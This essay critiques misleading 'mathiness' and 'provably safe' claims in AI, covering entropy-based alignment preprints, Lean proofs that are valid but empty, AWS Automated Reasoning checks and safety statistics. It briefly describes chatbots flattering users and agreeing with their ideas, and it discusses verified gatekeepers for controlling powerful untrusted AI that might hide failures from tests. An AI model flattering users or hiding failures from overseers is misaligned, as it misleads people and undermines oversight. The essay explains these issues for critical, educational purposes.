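Fadli states that noise always raises entropy on average. But the entropy of two goals is highest when they are equally likely, so a random nudge to their probabilities in either direction lowers it.

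The entropy of a system that starts out committed to one goal can only rise, because it starts at zero. A defender could say the law is meant for such systems, but any set of probabilities that starts at zero entropy behaves this way, whether or not it describes an AI. Machine-learning researchers often worry about the opposite, that a system will settle on one course of action too soon, so they reward it for keeping its entropy high. Fadli's reference list includes a well-known method of this kind, soft actor-critic, though it concerns the entropy of actions, not goals.

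Such counterexamples don't refute the physical law because it applies to isolated systems. A model in training isn't isolated, since data keeps pushing it in particular directions. Fadli's main intuition is that misaligned parameter settings vastly outnumber aligned ones, so a system that drifts will end up misaligned. But training finds settings that produce English sentences, even though settings that produce gibberish vastly outnumber them.

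No one can measure alignment work either. Fadli calls it a rate but gives the threshold in nats, with no unit of time. He counts training on human feedback as alignment work but doesn't explain how much feedback would amount to 20.4, so a developer couldn't tell whether a model was above or below the threshold. The formula implies that a model ten times larger would need only about 10 percent more alignment work. Fadli calls this "a quantitative basis for hope", but a safety budget based on the formula would have no evidence behind it. He concedes that the logarithm needs a more rigorous justification and that someone should measure the drift in real models.

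### An engineering principle and a stability proof

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar claim more cautiously. Liu, who works at a technology company in Shanghai, proposes that disorder in teams of AI agents grows exponentially, S(t) = S₀e^(αt). He describes this as an engineering principle, not a physical law, and the formula as an empirical fit. He writes that treating it as a law would make people expect precise measurements. He also says that finding a standard way to measure the disorder is an open problem, because his current index depends on subjective weights.

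These statements help a reader judge how far to trust the formula, but other parts of the paper are less restrained. One layer of the framework is still called "Physical Laws", and Liu writes that the formula "perfectly explains" why agents do well in short tests and badly in long use. As support, he reports that response times in a running system rose from 12.9 to 186.8 seconds over 33.6 days. A straight line fits these two points as well as an exponential curve does. The system's database also grew about 76-fold during the monitoring, which could slow down any software.

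Liu then offers a proof of Lyapunov stability. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 how to prove that a system returns to rest without solving its equations. If the system follows dx/dt = f(x) and rests at x = 0, the task is to find a function V that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves:

dV/dt = ∇V · f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

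A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is the usual picture, with V as the ball's energy, which friction wears away.

The method suits a controller that keeps a car in its lane, because engineers have equations for how steering moves the car and can measure its distance from the center of the lane in meters. V is often very hard to find by hand. University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* describes a team that trains a neural network to find V and then uses separate logic-based software to check that it meets the conditions. The result applies only to the car as the equations describe it, so it may not hold on an icy road.

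In Liu's proof, the system is

dS/dt = (α/C_m − γ) · S,

where C_m stands for the capability of the model and γ for the strength of his framework's intervention. He takes V = S² and shows that disorder dies away when γ is greater than α/C_m. This is correct, but the equation already says so. A savings account behaves the same way if the owner withdraws money at a higher rate than the bank pays interest. What a customer needs to know is whether disorder among real agents follows this equation, and Liu assumes that it does.

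### Energy

In physics, energy is a quantity measured in joules whose total stays constant in an isolated system. In machine learning, an energy-based model is one that gives each possible answer x a score E(x), with lower scores for better answers. Many such models turn the scores into probabilities with a formula from Boltzmann's physics,

P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with energy 1 is then about 7.4 times as likely as an answer with energy 3.

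Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), a vendor's blog post, uses the word "energy" properly. It defines energy as a learned score for how consistent a chain of reasoning is with the constraints of a problem. The software calculates that score, and the company doesn't claim that anything is conserved. The model may still have learned the score badly, and could give low energy, which signals consistency, to a hospital schedule that puts one nurse on two wards at once.

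Fadli's preprint also has an "alignment energy", modeled on Helmholtz free energy. He introduces an "effective Boltzmann constant" to turn entropy into energy. The real constant is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, but Fadli gives no value for his, and it isn't among the simulation's parameters. *The Nature of Intelligence* identifies intelligence with processes that consume energy to reduce entropy, a definition that also covers freezers.

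### Phase transitions

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a large-scale property of a system when another quantity crosses a critical value, as when water at sea level boils at 100 °C. Computer scientists have found a clear counterpart in random logic puzzles. In one standard type, where each clue involves three yes-or-no variables, large puzzles almost always have a solution with fewer than about 4.27 clues per variable, and almost never with more.

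*Entropy Collapse* meets part of this standard. It specifies a critical feedback strength and predicts that, for one class of systems, entropy will differ by at least 2.73 nats between the two states. A neural-network experiment found a difference of 2.92 nats. The prediction could have failed, so this result is some evidence, but hardly enough to support the subtitle's claim of a "universal failure mode of intelligent systems".

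Darragi's *From Black Hole Thermodynamics to a Provably Reliable AI* models false chatbot answers as a "computational phase transition" in which coherence collapses when a model would have to store information more densely than physics allows. The limit comes from black hole physics and is about 10⁶⁹ bits for a computer in a box with a surface area of one square meter. Llama 2 70B, the model in Darragi's experiments, takes up about 10¹² bits at 16 bits per parameter. Chatbots give false answers when they are far below the limit, so crossing it can't be the cause.

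Darragi includes a disclaimer that his work doesn't equate a language model with the space around a black hole, but he also writes that he relies on black hole physics "not by mere analogy, but by physical necessity".

Some of the mathematics in the preprint is standard. According to one theorem, if a property called curvature is high enough, a step of the model's processing brings different starting points closer together. This is a real form of stability, but it is unrelated to whether the model's answers are true, since a program that answers "Paris" to every question is also perfectly stable.

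Darragi also claims a "geometric conservation law", which works partly by resetting the model's weights to a constant overall size. Energy in an isolated system stays constant without anyone resetting it. A "conservation law of trust" would likewise need a measurable total that stays the same by itself.

### Mathiness

Critics in other fields have objected to this kind of writing for decades. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody full of meaningless physics in a cultural studies journal, whose editors took it for a serious article. *Fashionable Nonsense*, his later book with the physicist Jean Bricmont, criticizes well-known intellectuals for using terms from mathematics and physics without explaining why they applied. The book accepts metaphors but argues that they should explain something unfamiliar through something familiar. Few readers of literary theory know topology,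 so a metaphor drawn from it is unlikely to help them.

Sokal and Bricmont's targets mostly borrowed words, while the economist Paul Romer was concerned with papers that also contain working equations. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) defines mathiness as a mixture of words and symbols that leaves room for slippage between the two. Romer contrasts this with Robert Solow's theory of growth, in which "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations and also to machines and buildings that people can count. His example of mathiness is a paper that adds an input called "location" to the economy. Location has no unit of measurement, and the paper assumes without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra 5-year-old.

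In *Reactions to "Denialism"*, Romer compares the problem to computer code, which contains instructions for the machine and comments in ordinary language. The compiler, which translates the code, checks the instructions but ignores the comments, so a comment can be wrong even if the program runs correctly. In Fadli's preprint, the formula for entropy is like the instructions, and "divergence from intended goals" is like a comment that doesn't match them.

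"Mathiness" can itself become a term of abuse. Romer praised a critique of the economist Thomas Piketty by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, but Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* replied that Krusell and Smith's algebra was "untethered to the real world". A critic who uses the label should therefore show exactly where a word's meaning differs from that of its symbol.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) brought the complaint to AI research in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They described mathematics that "obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies" and warned that journalists and policymakers were now reading the papers. They also criticized three types of language misuse, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarizes. One is the suggestive definition, a new technical term whose everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has justified.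 "Ethical entropy" is an example. The formula contains nothing ethical, but a reader who sees the number rise will naturally think the system is becoming less ethical.

### Double meanings of "alignment" and "agent"

Established terms can mislead in the same way. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that much of the field's vocabulary has a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. They coin "glosslighting" for the practice of using such a term to evoke its everyday meaning while keeping the option to retreat to the technical one.

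In public debate, "alignment" suggests harmony between an AI system and human values. Developers often measure it by something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match human raters' preferences. A company could advertise an "aligned" assistant to hospitals and, after the assistant gave a patient dangerous advice, explain that "aligned" referred to its score on matching those preferences.

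In everyday use, an "agent" makes decisions and can be responsible for them. In computing, an agent can be any program that turns inputs into actions, and today's AI agents typically run a language model in a loop and let it use other software. LaCroix and colleagues accept that the technical meaning has a long and legitimate history, but they worry about moving between the two meanings. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the everyday meaning makes people more likely to blame the agent and overlook the company that gave it access.

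They call the double meanings "strategic" even when nobody intends to deceive. An engineer may sincerely use "aligned" in the technical sense while the sales department benefits from the everyday one. Their evidence is a set of examples from papers, company statements and headlines, so experiments would be needed to show how readers understand the words.

Calling an agentic system "simply a loop" goes too far, because it describes only the mechanism, and a buyer wants to know what the system can do without supervision. A loop around a capable model may do a great deal. A seller can avoid the ambiguity by describing the behavior: "In our test the assistant could read customer files but not delete them, and it refused 96 of 100 requests for other customers' data."

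### How chatbots help sincere authors

Romer feared that mathiness would spread because it is easy to produce. Chatbots have made it easier, including for people who don't realize they are producing it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post by the user eggsyntax on the discussion forum LessWrong, addresses these people. It describes people with no published research in the field who have had long conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot has helped them put their ideas into mathematical terms and told them the result is important. Words such as "recursive", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence" often appear.

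Suppose an engineer notices that AI agents become less reliable as they pass messages to one another. She asks a chatbot to express this mathematically, and it suggests that trust decays as T(t) = T₀e^(−λt). She then asks for a proof that trust approaches zero and a simulation, and the chatbot writes a correct proof and a program that draws the curve. It has done each task well, but she never asked whether anyone can measure trust or whether it decays this way, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may not raise either question.

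The post recommends giving the work to a different chatbot, with no memory of the earlier conversations, and asking for a critical review. The author shouldn't reveal whose work it is, because chatbots often praise what users present as their own. She should also decide in advance how much weight to give the review, and shouldn't take a critical review back to the first chatbot, which may talk her out of it. The next step is to publish a specific, measurable prediction and then run the experiment. For the engineer, this could mean predicting how many messages out of 1,000 will contain an error after five agents have passed them on.

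Some readers thought this standard too strict. Charlie Steiner replied that scientists often work without a hypothesis, for instance when building equipment or collecting observations, and that a simpler theory is progress even if it makes the same predictions as the old one. He preferred to ask whether the author knows the field and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax largely agreed but worried that people with an empty theory would take any exception as permission to skip the test. Steiner's objection is fair as an account of science, but a seller who says that a product keeps AI systems stable is already predicting what will happen to customers, so they can reasonably ask for the test.

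*Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) reports the concern that a boom in shoddy papers creates more work for reviewers and makes good studies harder to find. LessWrong now filters some submissions by origin and topic. Its notice on a rejected post about intelligence and entropy (Meewisse, 2026) includes the conditions that authors did not develop their ideas in long chats with a language model and that the post does not offer a new interpretation of physics. These conditions save moderators time, but they will sometimes exclude good work, and a rejection under them doesn't show that an idea is wrong.

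In an addendum, eggsyntax makes the same point about chatbots, which many scientists use productively. Fadli discloses that he used an AI assistant for references, language and editing, and says the theory and mathematics are his own. The undecided chatbot would be a counterexample to his theorem regardless of who wrote it.

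## Proofs that do not prove the advertised claim

A seller can have a correct proof and still advertise something it doesn't establish, as IBM did when publicizing its cryptosystem in 1998. This is easy to do with formal verification, which uses computer-checked logic to prove that a model of a system meets its specification. The computer has checked the proof, but few buyers know exactly which statement it proves.

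Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that recommends doses of painkillers and calls it "provably safe". The company has a computer-checked proof that the assistant never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual maximum for an adult. The advertisement follows from the proof only if four premises hold:

1. The specification captures what the hospital means by "safe".
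2. The model matches the world.
3. The running system matches the model.
4. The proof is valid.

The specification is wrong for a patient with severe liver disease, who may need a lower dose limit. The model is wrong if it assumes hospital records list everything a patient takes, but this patient has been buying a cold medicine that also contains paracetamol. The running system no longer matches the model if an update changes how the assistant converts milligrams to grams and the company doesn't repeat the proof. The proof stays valid in all these cases, so checking it again would not reveal the problem.

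Such a proof shows that everything the model M allows satisfies the specification S, which logicians write as M ⊨ S. The patient and the installed software don't appear in that formula. If a hospital estimates the chance of an important error at 5 percent for the specification, 10 percent for the model and 5 percent for the installed software, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 20 percent, and a longer proof wouldn't lower it.

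Dekker's algorithm is designed to stop two programs from using the same resource at once, but ACCU's *Formal Verification* notes that it is provably unsafe on machines where reading or writing a memory cell isn't a single indivisible step. A proof that assumes indivisible steps doesn't apply to those machines. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann points out that an outsider also needs good reason to trust that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

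Even very clear English is hard to turn into a specification. PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics contest, which researchers translated by hand into formal languages, including Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's AI system solved all 672 and found that 28 of the Lean versions, about 4 percent, didn't match the English. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. "Safe" is much vaguer than a contest problem, so a higher error rate in formalizing it wouldn't be surprising.

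### Valid but empty proofs

The Lean manual states that Lean can establish whether a statement has been proved, but "not whether it is the intended statement". The following program shows three ways a valid proof can be worthless. It describes a payment agent that should never pay more than $500.

```lean
def pay (request : Nat) : Nat := request

axiom trusted : ∀ r, pay r ≤ 500
theorem within_limit (r : Nat) : pay r ≤ 500 := trusted r

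def Safe (amount : Nat) : Prop := amount ≥ 0
theorem always_safe (r : Nat) : Safe (pay r) := Nat.zero_le _

theorem safe_below_zero (r : Nat) (h : r < 0) : pay r ≤ 500 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero r)
```

The first line defines an agent that pays any whole number of dollars someone requests. It will pay $501 or $1 million, yet Lean accepts all three theorems.

The theorem `within_limit` states exactly what a customer wants, but its proof cites an axiom that assumes the same thing. The axiom also contradicts the program, and a contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1. The proof of `always_safe` needs no such axiom, but the definition of "safe" includes any payment of at least zero dollars, which is every payment. `safe_below_zero` proves the $500 limit only for requests of less than zero dollars. No such requests exist, so the theorem is true but covers no payments,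 which logicians call vacuous truth.

These tricks are easy to spot in a dozen lines but harder to spot in a large project, where the definition of `Safe` may be in another file and a theorem may have ten hypotheses that conflict only in combination. The same flaws can occur without any intent to deceive. *CLEVER*, a set of 161 problems for testing AI systems that write verified programs, was compiled by hand partly to exclude specifications that a vacuous solution would satisfy.

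In Lean, the command `#print axioms within_limit` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, in this case the bad axiom, `trusted`. Most sound proofs use no axioms beyond the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, someone left a gap in the proof or in a result it depends on. A name containing `_native` means the proof relies on a calculation by compiled code, which Lean's core checker didn't repeat. Any other name is a custom axiom, and the proof supports the theorem only if that axiom is true.

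A custom axiom can be reasonable. A proof about a payment system might assume that nobody can forge a digital signature, much as Cramer and Shoup's proof assumed that certain problems are intractable. The seller should state such an assumption next to the claim. According to another page of the Lean manual, false axioms undermine every proof that uses them.

The command reports no axioms for `always_safe` or `safe_below_zero`, so a reader has to examine the definitions and hypotheses to find the problems. It helps to ask the seller for one case that the definition of "safe" rules out and one that meets all the theorem's hypotheses. The seller of this payment agent couldn't give an unsafe payment for `always_safe` or a request that `safe_below_zero` covers.

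The manual recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and suggests checking them with a tool called comparator. The customer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool verifies that the supplied proof establishes exactly that theorem using only permitted axioms. If the customer writes the wrong theorem, the tool will still accept a valid proof of it.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

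AWS first announced its Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a customer's written rules, under the title *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the steps in detail.

A language model extracts variables and rules from the customer's document to form a policy model, M. The customer can optionally inspect, test and correct M.

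When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, compares the translations. By default the check continues only if all three agree. The solver then looks for one of these results:

- Valid: M ∧ P ⊨ C, so the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.
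- Invalid: M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C, so the conclusion contradicts them.
- Satisfiable: neither holds, so the conclusion may be true or false.

In An and colleagues' example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. The low-season fee is $37.50, and a 40 percent senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax bring the total to $35.75. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents that are worth a dollar each at the gate. Using them limits the discount to 25 percent, which raises the pre-tax price to $38.13, but $9 of credits covers $15 of that. The visitor then spends $32.13 before tax and $35.34 with tax, which is less than $35.40.

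The solver found this case and reported the answer as Satisfiable. The language models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 wrongly called the same answer valid. The example is a good argument for using a solver, which doesn't overlook a combination of rules just because it is unusual.

The example also shows that the solver can't resolve an ambiguity in the policy. Under the policy, tax applies to "the final expense", and the rules in the example tax the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the park taxes the full $38.13 fee instead, the total with credits is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver's logic is correct on both readings, but only the park knows which one it meant.

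A proof from contradictory premises is empty, because such premises would make every conclusion Valid. AWS's solver therefore checks whether the premises contradict the policy model before it tests the conclusion, and reports "Impossible" if they do. An and colleagues found this problem with an airline's refund policy. Under the general rule, passengers who didn't take a flight that operated get no refund, but a later exception gives refunds to passengers denied boarding. The language model translated the general rule without limiting it by the exception, so the two rules contradicted each other for any passenger denied boarding.

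Only the solver's step is a proof, and AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* that the translation "may contain errors". It also warns customers against a rule that asserts `eligibleForParentalLeave` without a condition. Such a rule makes everyone eligible, which is the same fault that the `trusted` axiom has.

Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time employees after more than 12 months. A full-time employee says she has worked there for 18 weeks, but the language models record her tenure as 18 months. The solver will correctly prove from that record that she qualifies, and her employer will wrongly tell her that she can take leave. If all three models make this mistake, the translation gets the maximum confidence score of 1.0, because the score measures agreement between them. Agreement is weak evidence when models tend to make the same errors, as the panels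 of AI judges did.

*Position* (2026) argues that a system of this type still certifies its results, because a sound checker decides whether to accept them. This is true of the formal statement that the checker receives. But the paper's example is a system that proved 95 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark whose problems are already in formal language. An employee's question must first be translated into formal language, and the certificate covers only that translation.

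The fake doctor's note showed one limit, and the manual lists others that a buyer might not expect. The checks don't detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the chatbot in a message or document. They also don't block anything. AWS says they operate in "detect mode only", so a bank that switches them on but doesn't write software to act on the results will keep sending customers wrong answers.

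### What the 99 percent measures

In August 2025, AWS published two versions of its best-known figure, which may sound alike but can mean very different things. One appears in the title of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The other, in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), is "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

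Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. A service that recognizes 99 percent of the 9,500 correct answers approves 9,405 of them. It could also approve all or none of the 500 wrong answers, and the figure would still be 99 percent. "Verification accuracy" more naturally means the share of all verdicts that are right. If that share is 99 percent, 100 verdicts are mistaken, so at most 100 wrong answers get through.

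An and colleagues use a third measure, soundness, which they define as 1 − r, where r is the share of all checked answers that were wrong but approved. The table compares these meanings, taking each figure as exactly 99 percent. The last row uses the rates that An and colleagues measured at the strictest setting.

| Meaning of the figure | Correct answers approved, of 9,500 | Wrong answers approved, of 500 |
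|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers recognized | 9,405 | 0 to 500 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 9,400 to 9,500 | 0 to 100 |
| Soundness | 0 to 9,500 | 100 |
| Rates measured by An and colleagues | about 1,420 | about 9 |

Those rates come from 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, which the researchers ran three times each, for 1,689 verdicts. Counting each run separately, the service approved 10 of the 558 wrong answers, so it had a false acceptance rate (the share of bad outputs it let through) of 1.8 percent. Its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 percent. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 percent, and its overall accuracy was 42.4 percent.

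The 2025 announcements don't specify the measure or test used. If the measure was soundness, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a seriously misleading description, because the service failed to approve about 85 percent of the correct responses in this test.

Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot was wrong to begin with:

soundness = 1 − (share of answers that are wrong) × (false acceptance rate).

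An and colleagues measure soundness as the share of all requests that do not end in a wrong approval, because their customers wanted to know how likely a wrong approval was for any given request. If a chatbot is wrong once in a hundred answers, a filter that approves everything has 99 percent soundness, and one that approves nothing always has 100 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the measure "rewards abstention" and also report the share of correct answers approved.

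The low approval rate makes sense for some businesses, such as a bank that can send unapproved answers to its staff or have the chatbot revise them. In a test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. People also spent several hours correcting the airline's policy model, and wrong approvals fell from two to none, although that test contained only 18 wrong answers.

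The most useful comparison is with ordinary language models judging the same answers. When three verdicts had to agree, these judges approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones. Amazon's service approved a third as many wrong answers, but fewer than half as many correct ones. That could be worthwhile for a lender worried about promising loans to people who don't qualify. It is still a difference between two error rates, yet the announcement contrasts the product with "sampling outputs for quality" as though the product had no error rate. A valid proof has no accuracy rate, so the 99 percent must come from running the service on examples and counting the mistakes.

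An and colleagues note that they made many of the test's wrong answers mechanically, by removing a condition or reversing a claim, and that real chatbots may make subtler mistakes. Still, AWS could base an accurate advertisement on the test: "In our test, the service let through 1.8 percent of wrong answers and approved 15 percent of correct ones." *LEANGUARD* (2026) offers a model for wording the mathematical part. It presents a tool that checks whether an AI agent's proposed action complies with a reviewed policy, and it describes the tool's guarantees as "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs".

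### "Deterministic" and "correct"

A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Sellers often contrast deterministic checks with "probabilistic" language models, as though removing randomness would remove mistakes. *AWS Adds Automated Reasoning Guardrails to Verify AI Model Output* reports AWS's Byron Cook as saying that models don't create the same output every time, which can lead them to hallucinate.

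A deterministic system can still be wrong, as when a chatbot gives every customer the same incorrect refund deadline. Methods that use randomness can be extremely reliable. For example, cryptographic software often uses a random test to check whether a number is prime. In a standard version, each round has at most a one-in-four chance of missing that a number isn't prime, so after 20 rounds the chance is below one in a trillion.

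AWS's researchers changed their explanation for the limited use of language models in regulated industries. In one version of their paper on Automated Reasoning checks, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the models' "inherent stochasticity". In another version, An and colleagues attribute it to the lack of formal guarantees of correctness, which is the better explanation.

Determinism is useful because it lets engineers reproduce a failure and auditors repeat a decision. Amazon's service as a whole isn't deterministic, because it uses language models for the translation. For this reason, An and colleagues ran every test question three times.

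### Logical Intelligence's "provably correct" systems

The startup Logical Intelligence sells Aleph, a system that finds proofs, and Kona, a reasoning model. In a January 2026 press release, the company said it develops AI for uses where behavior must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely". An earlier product page, *AI formal verification*, offered to take a customer's code from "probably safe" to "provably safe".

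The company's case is strongest on the validity of the proofs. Aleph writes them in Lean, which checks every step, so a customer doesn't have to trust the AI that found them. Solving all of PutnamBench is good evidence that Aleph can find difficult proofs. The company also claims to generate long proofs "with 100% accuracy", which is less impressive because even a poor prover could be described this way if it discarded every attempt that Lean rejected.

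Whether the proof matches the running code is less certain. The company says it first translates the customer's code, such as a smart contract (a program that holds and transfers money on a blockchain), into Lean. Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit, but in older versions of Solidity, a common language for smart contracts, a number that passed its maximum started again from zero without raising an error. If the translation ignored this difference, Lean could accept a proof that no balance ever disappears while the real contract wiped one out. A careful translator would use fixed-size numbers, which Lean also supports, so a customer should ask how the translation handles numbers.

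*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar method, in which AI agents translate a program and its documentation before proving anything. The paper warns against calling this "end-to-end formal verification", since the translations aren't all formally checked, and uses the more modest name "formal program reasoning".

Logical Intelligence's *Automatic Formal Verification for Code Generation* calls the guarantee from formal verification "narrower than people sometimes assume", because a proof shows that code meets its formal specification, which may not match what people wanted. As with AWS, the company's technical explanation is more careful than its advertising.

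The claims for Kona are harder to support. Logical Intelligence's *Kona 1.0* has the headline "Certainty, Not Probability" and says the model "replaces trust with proof". Yet the company's article on code generation calls the energy score that such models learn an "imperfect verifier". A bad score wastes time but can't make a false theorem pass if Kona only suggests where to look for a proof and Lean checks the result. But if Kona's score alone decides whether a power station may open a valve, the decision has no proof behind it. The Kona page says the company builds the layer that decides which actions are allowed, and mentions no separate checker.

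The press release also says that Kona will allow correctness guarantees "to persist as systems evolve". A proof applies only to the modeled version of the system. After a change, the company has to prove the affected parts again, and if a factory installs a different pump, the company has to correct the model first. Aleph's proofs for PutnamBench took six hours and cost $74 on average, so repeating a small proof may be affordable, but the company still has to find out that the pump has changed.

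Logical Intelligence's more recent page, *Aleph*, lists formally verified software as one of several specialized products, a claim that is easier to defend. It doesn't use the phrase "provably correct".

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers believe "provably safe" could become an accurate description of very powerful AI. In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that only proof can guarantee control of such systems. Tests can miss a failure that a clever system hides or that nobody thought to look for, but no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible.

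Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. People could let a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proof and use a simple, trusted program to check it. The two researchers also suggested converting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify, and building hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it follows the rules.

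Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that we don't have a complete set of rules for the physical world. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions of most real situations well enough to derive strong guarantees. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, researchers would need a model of what it does inside a human body. His objection is mainly to the premise that the model matches the world, so finding proofs faster doesn't answer it.

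Defenders reply that a useful model can leave things out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world, which can include uncertainty. Ammann's plan gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. It also proposes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model, and backup controllers for systems such as power grids. Another option is to prove a narrower claim, such as that a DNA synthesizer makes only sequences on an approved list, although biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

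These replies rebut the demand for a complete model, which engineers don't have for bridges either. But neither side has settled whether anyone can build a model for general-purpose AI that is cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. A model that assumes the worst about everything unknown may forbid almost any action by an AI agent with internet access, while a less cautious model may omit the way the agent actually causes harm.

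Proofs have a better record for conventional software. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). In an American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a helicopter that can carry a crew. Such results show that proofs can improve security in practice, but not that a similar proof is possible for a chatbot, whose intended behavior nobody has fully specified.

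Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, and has a budget of £59 million. Its 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The 2026 plan says timely international agreement on this has become less likely. It also moves £18 million from training specialized AI models to building verification tools, because general AI models improved faster than expected.

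ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now says the aim is to use large numbers of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA doesn't say that Dickson was right, and it still hopes to extend the work to energy grids and medical devices. But the premises are easiest to check in software, because engineers can write down exactly what a program should do and compare the proof with the code. Ammann is also precise about the strength of the results, saying that every theorem in the planned database would be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", which means assuming that both are sound.

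In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration. The firewall could help protect a power grid from attackers who use AI, without requiring a proof about any AI model.

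## Safety numbers without the evidence behind them

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases checked. Sellers often publish the rate without either number. An advertised error rate of 5 percent could come from 1 failure in 20 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. It could also come from 5,000 failures in 100,000 cases, which is compatible only with a true rate very close to 5 percent.

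A company that reports an error rate has to define the error, because a buyer needs to know more than the count. Stanford University (2026) described a pilot of an AI system that drafts hospital discharge summaries. Feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent. A company could call any of these its error rate. One physician thought that one summary was likely to cause moderate harm because of an omission, which a hallucination rate would not include. The system reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drugs as a precaution for an unrelated condition.

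Independent reviewers decided that the same summary posed no risk, so the number of harmful summaries depends on who judges them. It also depends on who picks them, because the sample will contain more errors than usual if physicians comment mainly when something catches their eye. With 2 hallucinations in 100 summaries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 0.2 to 7 percent. If researchers repeated the study many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

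The definition should include the unit being counted, such as an answer or a sentence. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* examined 432 answers about heart failure and counted an answer as hallucinated if at least one clinically meaningful statement in it contradicted the guidelines, lacked evidence or could mislead a patient. Counting by sentence would give a much lower figure. For example, a chatbot that gets one sentence in 100 wrong has an error rate of 1 percent by sentence. If its answers are 20 sentences long and the errors fall at random, about 18 percent of its answers will contain an error.

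Buyers often can't compare published hallucination rates because studies define hallucination differently. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, didn't combine their results, partly for this reason.

### Pieces Technologies' "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies (2023), a healthcare AI company in Dallas, announced in August 2023 that its software had written a million summaries of hospital patients' care. Healthcare Innovation's *Children's Health Among Participants in Pieces' $25M Funding Round* describes the summaries as about 100 words long. Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 percent, which it also wrote as the proportion "<.001".

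Later that year, Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems* gave the claimed rate as "under 0.001%", or 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the earlier .001. The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive had said in August that the error rate was "improving rapidly". Someone could also have copied .001 and added a percent sign. A hospital would need the underlying counts to tell which happened. For the 2 million summaries Pieces had written by then, the first rate allows up to 2,000 severe errors and the second up to 20.

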